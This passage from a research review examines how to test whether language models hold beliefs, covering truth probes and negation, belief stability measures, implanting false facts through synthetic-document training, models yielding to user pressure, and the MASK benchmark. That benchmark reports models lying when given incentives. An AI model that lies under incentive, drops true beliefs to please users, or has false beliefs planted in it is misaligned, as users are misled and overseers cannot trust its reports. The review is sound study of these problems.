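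The proof shows that such probes exist, but they might not be linear, and training might not find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, film reviews labelled positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. On these prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. In many training runs, CCS learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

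A second experiment is closer to the embedded clauses that linguists study. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The sentence commits only Alice to the claim, but her view became the most prominent feature of the activations. The effect depended on emphasis, and the opinion had to be repeated several times to produce a similarly clear result in a model trained to follow instructions.

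The coherence rule may contribute little to the method's success. Farquhar and colleagues cite a finding that taking the most prominent difference between the two versions works 97% to 98% as well as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

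The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann pointed out in 2023 that coherence can't distinguish truth from closely related features such as common belief. The probability that a sentence is "true and widely believed" and the probability that it is "false or not widely believed" add up to 1, so a probe for the first property would look just as coherent as a probe for truth.

### Negation and two truth directions

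Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt an earlier method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, training probes for the model LLaMA 30B on labelled, mostly affirmative sentences. These probes failed on negated versions. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), the probes failed even when the training data included some negated sentences. They had evidently learned something that coincides with truth only in affirmative sentences.

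Later in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that transferred between topics and to negated sentences. Garg compares their published results with those of classifiers that use wording alone. The table gives the accuracy of each, where chance is 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone (%) | Llama 2 13B probe (%) | Llama 2 70B probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Spanish translations, negated | 50 | 96 | 99 |
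| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The probes transferred very well to negated sentences on a new topic if their training had included negation, but the larger model's probe did worse than chance when trained only on affirmative sentences. So Marks and Tegmark's results conflict less with Levinstein and Herrmann's than their conclusions might suggest. The last row shows a similar reversal without any "not". Replacing "larger than" with "smaller than" makes a true sentence false, and the smaller model's probe got nearly everything backwards.

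In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure by proposing two truth directions instead of one. In their account, the activations for a sentence are approximately

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for sentences of that kind, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false whatever the polarity. The polarity-dependent direction t_P reverses when the sentence is negated. The signs in the table show which way each sentence moves along the two directions.

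| Sentence | True? | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | + | − |
| Paris is not in France. | No | − | + |

The last column is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, with or without "not". So the polarity-dependent direction shows whether the claim would be true without the "not". Affirmative sentences alone can't distinguish the two directions, because they always have the same sign along both.

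It follows from the equation that a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative sentences points along t_G + t_P. True negated sentences move along t_G − t_P, so how well the probe separates them from false ones depends on

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the general direction is stronger than the polarity-dependent one, the probe transfers to negated sentences. If the two are equally strong, it performs at chance on them, and if the polarity-dependent direction is stronger, it labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. The same training method can therefore produce any of the three results.

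A researcher can avoid the reversal by using both affirmative and negated sentences to estimate the two directions separately. *Social Priors* (2026) did this with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, and the resulting general direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on both kinds of sentence.

### How the result depends on the layer

Earlier studies mostly probed one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were almost perfect on other affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both kinds of sentence.

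Poulis and colleagues explain the change by measuring how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each of the two directions accounted for. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for the polarity-dependent direction and 0.1 for the general one. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, both were about 0.33. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture captures a transition in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how models represent truth.

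Layer choice may also explain part of the pattern in Bao and colleagues' results. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even if it was only slightly better than guessing. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues conclude that stronger models have more consistent truth directions. But they probed only one layer per model, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12, around where the two directions are equally strong. Probes a few layers later in that model might have succeeded on more topics.

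Layer choice can't explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in late layers, where Poulis and colleagues' results suggest probes should transfer. The model may matter too, since Poulis and colleagues tested only models trained to follow instructions.

### How further training changes the reading of "not"

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The table shows how well two of them, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, judged negated geographical statements before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. Scores are given as d′, where 0 means the model can't tell true from false, negative values mean it tends to get them the wrong way round, and 4.54 is the maximum here.

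| Tested on negated statements | OLMo 2 before | OLMo 2 after | Apertus before | Apertus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Probe trained on affirmative statements | −1.28 | 0.69 | −1.43 | 3.05 |
| Model's own answers | 0.80 | 3.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

Before fine-tuning, one probe classified the negated statements perfectly and the other classified them backwards. Laubrock takes the perfect score to mean that the model had combined the fact with the negation but didn't use the result in its answers. A simpler possibility is that the probe detected cities paired with the wrong country. If every statement in a set contains "not", the statements with mismatched pairs are exactly the true ones, so a probe trained on that set can get a perfect score even if the model has ignored the "not". Only a probe that classifies affirmative and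 negated sentences correctly along the same direction, as in *Social Priors*, rules this out.

The second probe gives better evidence that fine-tuning changed something, since its reading went from backwards to correct in both models. The models' answers also improved. To find where the change occurred, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original ones. In OLMo 2, copying the activations for the words of the statement at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying the activations for those words never produced more than 23%, but copying the activations for the text after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, produced 96% at layer 10.

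So fine-tuning seems to have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, while in Apertus it mainly changed a later step. This makes Apertus more likely than OLMo 2 to have had the information before fine-tuning but failed to use it. But the activations after the statement already include the results of the model's earlier processing, so the experiment can't show exactly which computation changed.

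Laubrock's results also show that a model's answers can be more or less accurate than its probe. Most of the original models answered less accurately than their probes. But the fine-tuned OLMo 2 answered much more accurately than the probe trained on affirmative statements, so a weak probe result doesn't mean that the model lacks the information.

### Questions and other logical forms

Researchers have tested truth probes on statements that follow a question and on questions followed by an answer. No published study appears to have tested one on a question alone, such as "Is Paris in France?", which is neither true nor false.

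Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, which greatly changed the truth direction. For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. Probes trained on plain statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was present. The added text also meant that the last character the model read was a colon instead of a full stop, but the results were similar when both versions ended with a full stop.

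A probe's accuracy may fall when a question is added because the model's belief changed, or because the question changed how the model prepares its answer and therefore where the information about truth appears. Training a second probe on prompts with the question would help to separate these explanations. If the second probe can tell true statements from false ones, the information is still there in another form.

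Chat formatting seems to disrupt probes less. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain text to the same kind of statements in a chat format, and it scored close to that format's ceiling of about 0.98. The format shifted all the scores up or down but mostly preserved their order, so researchers can compare scores more safely within one format than between two.

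Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B could identify correct answers to exam and trivia questions better than chance. Including examples in the prompt improved the probes' performance, even when some of the examples were wrong. They also used a probe to filter the model's own trivia answers. The model was right 55% of the time overall and 64% of the time among the answers the probe accepted, so more than a third of the accepted answers were still wrong.

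Probes also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or", although "or" was harder for some topics. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts did much worse on sentences that involved counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model encoded some information about whether the longer sentences were true, but along a different direction.

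### Statements placed in context

Schouten and colleagues put related sentences before a claim to test whether this changed the probe's reading of the claim. One of their datasets uses school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. Each prompt labels relevant facts, such as "December is during the winter for New York", as correct or incorrect, and then proposes an answer. The other dataset describes pictures the model can't see. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" is labeled a correct or incorrect description, and is followed by the claim that the children are wet.

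The table shows the average probability that a mass-mean probe on Llama 2 7B assigned to the final claim. The probe was trained on prompts that included the preceding sentences and always described them as correct.

| What the prompt says about the preceding sentences | Science: right answer | Science: wrong answer | Picture: claim that follows | Picture: claim that conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
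| Correct | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Incorrect | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.23 |

In the science questions, calling the facts incorrect almost erased the difference between right and wrong answers. The facts were still true, so a model relying on its own knowledge would still have preferred the right answer, December. The probe seems to have followed what the prompt asserted. That is appropriate when the task is to work out what follows from a text, but a test of belief needs to measure the model's own view. However, Llama 2 7B is a small, old model and may not have known many of the answers without help.

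The pictures produced nearly the opposite result. The description was the only evidence, so calling it incorrect should have made a large difference, but the probe still gave 0.79 to the claim that followed from it. The word "incorrect" had little effect on the probe's output, much as "not" has little effect on early-layer probes. Some of this may come from a known flaw in the dataset, where the label can often be predicted from the final claim alone.

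Irrelevant context also affected the probes. Schouten and colleagues replaced the preceding sentences with unrelated ones or random characters, which should have made no difference. For probes trained without context, this often changed the scores about as much as relevant sentences did. For the probe in the table, the change was still 0.5 to 0.7 times as large. So a researcher who sees a probe's score change after a false presupposition needs to check that unrelated text of the same length doesn't have the same effect.

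Training a model to follow instructions made it more likely to accept what the prompt states. After this training, the probe's reading of a claim in the later layers of OLMo 7B depended more on whether the prompt described the preceding sentences as correct.

To test whether the truth direction plays a part in these inferences, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations for the preceding facts towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, then read the probe's score for the answer. The score fell for answers that followed from the facts and rose for those that conflicted with them. The largest change was about 10 percentage points.

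This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing one statement's position along the direction changes the next statement's position, as we would expect if the model used the direction in reasoning. But the experiment measured this effect only along the same direction it had altered, not in the model's answers.

### Embeddings that nobody has tested

Researchers have tested truth probes thoroughly on only one of the linguists' four operators, negation. Conditionals have had some attention. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* trains probes to estimate conditional credence, but its estimates from joined statements change when the statements are reordered. Questions have appeared only alongside statements, as in the experiments above. No published test appears to cover sentences with "might" or "perhaps", or clauses that a sentence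 presupposes.

The closest work on modality, *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), finds directions in a model's activations that separate possible from impossible events, and uses them to estimate whether people would call a scenario possible. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the estimate was 0.09 for cleaning a cloud, which 5% of people called possible, and 0.67 for staying awake for five days, which 53% called possible. The sentences tested don't contain words like "might", so the results don't show how such words would affect a truth probe.

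Modals would be a useful test for facts the model doesn't know. The model should accept the sentence with "might not" but be undecided about the one with "not". A probe that gave both sentences the same score would be treating "might not" as "not".

Researchers could test probes on presupposed clauses with prompts that Du and colleagues used to test models' replies, such as "Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France?" They could read the activations at the end of the clause about London, without having to give the whole question a truth value. Only the clause and the words before it could affect this reading, because a model processes text in one direction. The probe would need training on clauses in the middle of sentences, since a probe trained at full stops may not work there.

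### Stability in a probe and stability in a belief

A linguist's projection test and a probe test both change the form of a sentence and check that something stays the same. In the projection test it is the speaker's commitment, and in the probe test it is the direction that separates true from false. But a probe can keep working across many forms because it tracks something that is usually correlated with truth.

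*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that its truth probes may instead track plausibility, meaning how coherent or likely a statement is. "Paris is in France" is both true and likely to be written, and a good probe for either property would pass most of the tests described here. Negated sentences help to separate the two, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true but unlikely to be written.

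A probe may also track the answer that someone expects instead of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on examples in which the model follows its instructions can't tell truth from the prescribed answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which studied Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four. But they did poorly on two tests that separated truth from expectation, one in which the model told users what they wanted to hear and one in which users expected and wanted false statements.

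Even a perfect truth probe might not detect beliefs, because a model can be wrong. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for truth should reject the claim and a probe for belief should accept it. Researchers usually avoid such cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers to each question. It then discards the questions on which the assistant's answer is wrong. This makes sense for its purpose, which is to see whether probes can find knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a role. But it leaves only facts on which truth and default belief agree, so the results can't show which of them a probe detects. The discarded questions would be the most useful ones for that. (Whether a representation that passed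 would count as a belief depends on further criteria.)

Presupposed clauses could help show whether a probe tracks the model's beliefs or what the text takes for granted. For example, the false clause "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could follow either "Tom discovered that" or "Tom thinks that". A probe that tracks the speaker's commitments should score the clause much higher after "discovered", because only that verb presupposes it. If the model knows the capital, a probe that tracks its beliefs should score the clause low after both verbs, even when the "discovered" sentence is negated, turned into a question, or placed under "perhaps" or "if". With "Canberra" in place of "Sydney", that probe should give high scores throughout. If the scores for both cities were higher after "discovered" than after "thinks", the probe would be tracking the presupposition, even if it had done well on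 plain statements.

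## Do beliefs hold under challenge and alongside the model's other beliefs?

An embedding test keeps a claim the same and changes the grammar around it. Other tests mostly keep the grammar and change the claim's wording, the other claims in the prompt, the task or the pressure from the user. A belief could pass an embedding test and fail one of these. For example, a model might name Canberra as Australia's capital after every carrier sentence but switch to Sydney after a user argues for it over several turns.

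### Paraphrase and entailment

Early work focused on wording and simple logic. In 2021, Hase and colleagues measured how consistently their small models answered reworded questions before editing them. On one set of questions, the models gave the same answer to pairs such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" 69.5% of the time. On a set built from Wikidata, they did so only 25.8% of the time. On the first set, the models were more consistent when their answer was right (92%) than when it was wrong (61%).

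The results for logic were mixed. For example, if a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain. When a model was right about the first kind of claim, it was also right about the second 85.6% of the time. By the same rule, a model that denies that vipers have brains should deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed the rule in this direction only 16.5% of the time. They had probably learned most of these facts separately, which would produce a high score on the first check even if the two beliefs were unconnected.

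Hase and colleagues also changed one answer at a time and recorded which other answers changed with it. Some changes affected hundreds of other answers, and the researchers could see no reason why particular claims were linked.

### Graded belief stability

The September 2026 paper *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* measures how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. It adapts an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who counts a belief as stable if its probability stays above a threshold given any proposition that the believer doesn't reject. The paper replaces this yes-or-no condition with a proportion:

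γ(P) = (number of x in X with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x in X)

Here P is the belief, t is the threshold, and X contains every other proposition that the model believes or is undecided about. Pr(P | x) is the model's credence in P given x. A score of 1 means this credence stays above t for every x in X.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. The model doesn't reject any of the five propositions, including one about Norminsk, a made-up city. Its credence that Oslo is in Norway is 0.90, as is its credence that Paris is in France. The threshold is 0.60.

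| Condition x | Credence that Oslo is in Norway, given x | Credence that Paris is in France, given x |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.89 | – |
| Oslo is in Norway | – | 0.90 |
| Surat is in India | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| **Stability** | **3 of 4 = 0.75** | **4 of 4 = 1** |

The two beliefs are equally strong on their own, but the one about Oslo is less stable. The model is right to give up the belief that Oslo is in Norway if Oslo is assumed to be in Sweden, but it should already have ruled out Sweden.

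To identify a model's beliefs, the researchers use a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. They set the threshold for belief at the lowest "true" probability among statements the probe classes as true. With three classes, that threshold can be as low as about a third, so some of the "beliefs" may be weak.

A model's conditional credence is not directly observable, so the researchers estimate it from the sentence "Given x, P", using a second probe trained on 6,750 sentences of this form.

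The estimate therefore relies on embedding a claim in a conditional, so a low score may mean that the model processes "given" badly rather than that its belief is fragile. Using "given" instead of "if" could also matter, because "given x" usually takes x for granted, whereas "if x" leaves it open. This makes "Given Oslo is in Sweden" similar to the false presuppositions in the Canberra test.

As a check, the researchers also probed sentences of the form "x and P" and calculated the conditional credence from the results. This method put most scores close to 1, but its ranking of beliefs correlated positively with the first method's in every case, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular score.

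The study covered 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. With the "Given x, P" method, the typical model's average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs. The researchers tested each belief only against statements from the same domain, so these differences depend partly on which statements each dataset contains.

A belief's strength explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Some of the rest was systematic, because the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. The correlations between models were weak (typically 0.2 to 0.3), and they might come from the wording of the sentences, which was the same for every model.

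To see whether the measure predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs of similar strength but different stability. They asked the model whether each claim was true, then had a user disagree three times. Let u₀ be the probability of the model's first answer and u₁, u₂ and u₃ the probabilities of the same answer after each challenge. The movement is

M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3

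The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models in each domain. But the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in just 11 of the 36 model-domain pairs. M also counts a belief as having moved if it grew firmer under challenge. The link to behaviour is real but small, and it doesn't show that less stable beliefs are more likely to be abandoned.

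High stability isn't always good either. The researchers point out that a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would be very stable.

### Unfamiliar statements in the prompt

An earlier study by Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used the same domains. They put 100 statements before a question about whether a claim was true, false or neither. Some lists contained made-up names, as in the sentence about Norminsk. Others came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." The researchers then counted the true claims that the model accepted without the list but not with it.

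For city locations, the median model abandoned just over half of the true claims after reading a made-up list, compared with 27% after reading a list from fiction. For word definitions, it abandoned 49% or 67% after a made-up list, depending on how the researchers had generated the names, compared with 34% after a list from fiction. Many of the abandoned claims were ambiguous or obscure, such as one that placed Lima in the United States (there is a Lima in Ohio).

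Most of these changes may not be changes of belief. A model that has just read 100 sentences about places that don't exist might treat the questions as being about an invented world. "Neither" would then be a sensible answer, but the study counts it as abandoning the claim.

Dies and colleagues also ran a version with truth probes, in which fewer than 8% of accepted claims changed status. This result isn't comparable with the results from the models' answers, so it doesn't show that the models' internal beliefs were steadier than their answers. In the probe version, the researchers added nothing to the prompt. They retrained the probe with the made-up or fictional statements labelled as true, so the model's activations for the real claims didn't change. To compare beliefs with answers, they would have had to probe each claim after the model had read the list.

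### Implanted facts

With an ordinary fact, a researcher can't be sure how a model came to accept it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got around this by implanting 24 false facts themselves, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision in 2022, while others contradicted basic science. They compared three methods:

- Prompting: instructions at the start of the conversation present the falsehood as true.
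- Direct editing: an algorithm changes the weights that link one idea to another, for example so that the model links baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F.
- Synthetic documents: the model trains on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the falsehood as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

They then measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts. The first is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that figure when writing code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the fact through prompting or synthetic documents usually passed these tests, but models edited directly mostly failed.

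Second, the researchers tested whether the belief survives scrutiny. They warned the model that its recent training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense. They also had it look for errors in a text that agreed with the falsehood, and had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the falsehood. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, unless it was blatantly false. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. One model considered that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on the false figure of 450°F.

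The third part is whether a truth probe classifies the implanted fact like a real one. An ordinary probe classified most falsehoods implanted through prompting and synthetic documents as true. But probes that Slocum and colleagues trained specifically to pick out implanted falsehoods caught all but the most plausible ones. The model may still have believed the falsehoods they caught. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

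One model was trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the correct inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false. Each test alone would therefore lead to a different conclusion about whether the model believed the false law.

In one version of the critique request, however, the researchers told the model that another model "with some false beliefs" had written the text, and asked what was false. This implies that the text contains an error, so the model might simply have picked the likeliest candidate. That can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same instruction often missed the error when the implanted fact was more plausible. The gravity model must have kept some of its original knowledge, which the request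 brought out. Asking it to critique a text that states the correct law would show how much the instruction influenced its answer. If it rejected that law too, its first critique would be poor evidence of what it believed.

Tests in which a wrong answer would cause real harm help to distinguish belief from pretence. An ordinary model told to pretend that a falsehood was true did so convincingly in most tests, but much less often in these. Models trained on synthetic documents were more likely than the pretending model to keep to moderately plausible falsehoods when harm was at stake.

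Models trained on synthetic documents to believe a falsehood often abandoned it when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a detailed false account had a similar effect on an ordinary model's true beliefs. Abandoning a belief after seeing apparently authoritative documents is therefore not a sign that the belief was implanted or shallow.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine prompting with synthetic documents. They trained a single model, Qwen 3 8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each of which stated its fact in a marked field at the start. They then put a new falsehood in that field and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. On questions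 about consequences and rough estimates, the model did almost as well as models trained on a single fact, but it abandoned the falsehood more easily when a user challenged it.

The original model also usually answered as if the false fact were true, but its answers mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. The training may therefore have produced a belief, or it may have taught the model to play along without saying so. To investigate, Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the model's middle layers. These signs were common when the original model dealt with a false fact and rare in the trained model. This is evidence against the second explanation, although the belief still depends on one line of the prompt.

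Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model directly for acting on the fact without citing the prompt, and they warn that this makes their measure less trustworthy. A model trained on a test of belief may learn to pass it without acquiring the belief. The same worry would apply to an embedding test if developers trained models on it.

Even without such training, a belief can pass tests of this kind and still not shape what the model learns from later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found this for a belief they had implanted. Stating the same idea in the training prompts did shape what the model learned.

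### Core beliefs under debate

People hold some beliefs so firmly that they keep them even when they can't answer an argument against them. Someone who loses a debate with a sceptic about whether the Earth is round will normally still think it is. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models protect any beliefs this way.

The test used five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. In each conversation, a user pressed one of these on the model for 20 turns without offering any evidence. Depending on the turn, the user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model can't verify what it learned in training, exploited its earlier concessions, or criticised its way of arguing. The model failed if it endorsed the falsehood or openly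 suspended judgement.

Sokol and colleagues tested five beliefs and found at least one failure for every model. The eight models from October 2025 typically failed within three to eight turns. Some of the eight from February 2026 resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on their predecessors, but they were more vulnerable to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected patterns in text, then withdrew the claim itself for that reason. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five beliefs didn't work as core beliefs under the conditions tested.

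The criterion for failure is strict, though, because the researchers ran each conversation five times and counted one lapse in any run as a failure. In a supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 gave way in none of 65 turns across the five topics. The later result shows that failure is possible but not that it is common. The study also didn't test less central facts, so it can't show whether models give way less often on arithmetic than on trivia. The researchers didn't put people through the same conversations either.

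Another possible explanation is that the model is playing along with the user. The researchers excluded replies that a model explicitly called hypothetical, but a model can play along without saying so, especially when the user demands a plain statement with no caveats. Gemini 3 Pro stated that evolution is false, then retracted this a turn later, explaining that it had been trying to follow the user's framework. GPT-5.2 made this distinction in advance, offering to accept a flat Earth as a premise for the conversation but not as a fact. Yet when the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" persona, it eventually suspended judgement about the Moon landing, so its resistance depended partly on the role it was playing.

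The tasks that Slocum and colleagues used would help test this. After a model has said that the Earth is flat, the user could ask it to plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney. If the model still planned the route on a globe, it would have changed what it said but not the information it acts on.

### Checking beliefs in a test of lying

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so a test of lying must first establish what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with consistency checks.

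Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another model reads the replies and records the answer each one implies. If these answers agree, the researchers treat the shared answer as the model's belief, whether or not it is true. If they conflict, the researchers record "no belief" and the benchmark can't count the model as lying.

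A separate prompt gives the model a reason to answer falsely, such as a request to write a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from a false answer. Ren and colleagues call the reply a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. They avoid prompts that mention new evidence, because the evidence might genuinely change the model's belief. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

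How often a model appears to lie depends on how strict the consistency check is. A model that answers inconsistently has few beliefs to contradict, so it can get a good honesty score for that reason alone. Larger models passed the check more often, so more of their answers could count as lies. Ren and colleagues therefore also calculated some results excluding cases where a model had no belief.

Three neutral questions mainly show that the model's answer is repeatable, and a repeatable answer could still depend on the wording. Adding a negated question and a few carriers with false presuppositions would make the check stricter by testing for this. But if the model misread an added question, as it easily could with negation, the check would wrongly count a belief as "no belief".

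Suppose a model says that 2 + 2 = 4 when asked neutrally, but that 2 + 2 = 5 under pressure. Sokol and colleagues would say that it has failed to protect a core belief, while under the MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, it still has the belief and has lied about it. Asking the model again once the pressure is off helps to decide between these interpretations. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o by inviting it to step out of its role and say whether it had lied. Its reports matched the benchmark's classifications 84% of the time, which suggests that it had usually kept track of its original answer.

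### How the tests compare

The table lists these tests alongside the embedding tests. In every row, a failure has at least one explanation other than the lack of a stable belief.

| Test | What changes | What should stay the same | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposed claim | The sentence that takes the claim or its rival for granted | Credence in the claim | The model defers to the user, or mere mention of the rival affects it |
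| Negated claim | "Not" | The two credences add up to 1 | The model misprocesses "not" or prefers "yes" or "no" |
| Paraphrase | Wording | The answer | The model reacts to wording, or the paraphrase differs slightly in meaning |
| Entailment | Which of two linked claims the model judges | The logical relation between the answers | The model learned the facts separately |
| Graded stability | Another claim that the model doesn't reject | Credence above the threshold | The model hasn't ruled out a rival, or the probe misreads "given" |
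| Unfamiliar statements | A list of made-up claims in the prompt | Acceptance of true claims | The model thinks the questions are about an invented world |
| Belief depth | The task, or the scrutiny the fact receives | Use and defence of the implanted fact | Old and new information coexist, or the request hints at an error |
| Core beliefs | Social and sceptical pressure | Endorsement of the claim | The model is playing along |
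| MASK's belief check | Repeated and indirect neutral questions | The answer they imply | The model has misread a question, or the judging model has misread a reply |

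## Can such tests show whether a model has beliefs at all?

A model that names Canberra after every carrier sentence gives stable answers. Whether it believes that Canberra is the capital depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Such answers can establish a belief on one account but be only indirect evidence of it on another.

### Four accounts of belief

On a dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to speak and act as if it were true. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a behavioural version that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wrote for language models. In this version, a model believes a claim if, when asked about it directly, it consistently states the claim or says things that fit with it. A model that always names Canberra when asked directly for Australia's capital meets this definition,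 even if it answers "Did Tom find out that Sydney is the capital?" without correcting the mistake. It would fail a broader definition that also covered replies to loaded questions. A dispositionalist therefore has to decide which situations matter before an embedding test can show whether a model has beliefs.

Ward and colleagues asked models about sets of three claims, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". They counted the answers as coherent if a model accepted all three, and as incoherent if it accepted the first two but rejected the last. They conclude that models can show consistent beliefs, but warn that question-answering gives only a narrow view of those beliefs. Adding negated claims would also detect models that answer "yes" to everything.

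Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes the view as holding that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. The system's internal workings aren't directly relevant. For an interpretationist, an embedding test provides more behaviour to explain, and attributing a belief is justified if it helps predict the answers to plain, negated and loaded questions together.

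On a representational account, a belief is an internal state that carries information about the world and guides behaviour. Stable answers are indirect evidence of such a state, because researchers still have to find it and show that the model uses it.

A fourth account treats belief as a public commitment that other people can hold the believer to. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a related idea called mindshaping. When people attribute a belief to someone, they set expectations about how that person should act, which helps people coordinate. Embedding matters here because speakers are answerable for what they presuppose as well as what they assert. If a model's reply presupposes a falsehood, the researcher should object and see whether the model defends the claim or withdraws it, and whether it keeps to the correction.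 A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations can keep a commitment only within the current conversation.

### One number behind many answers

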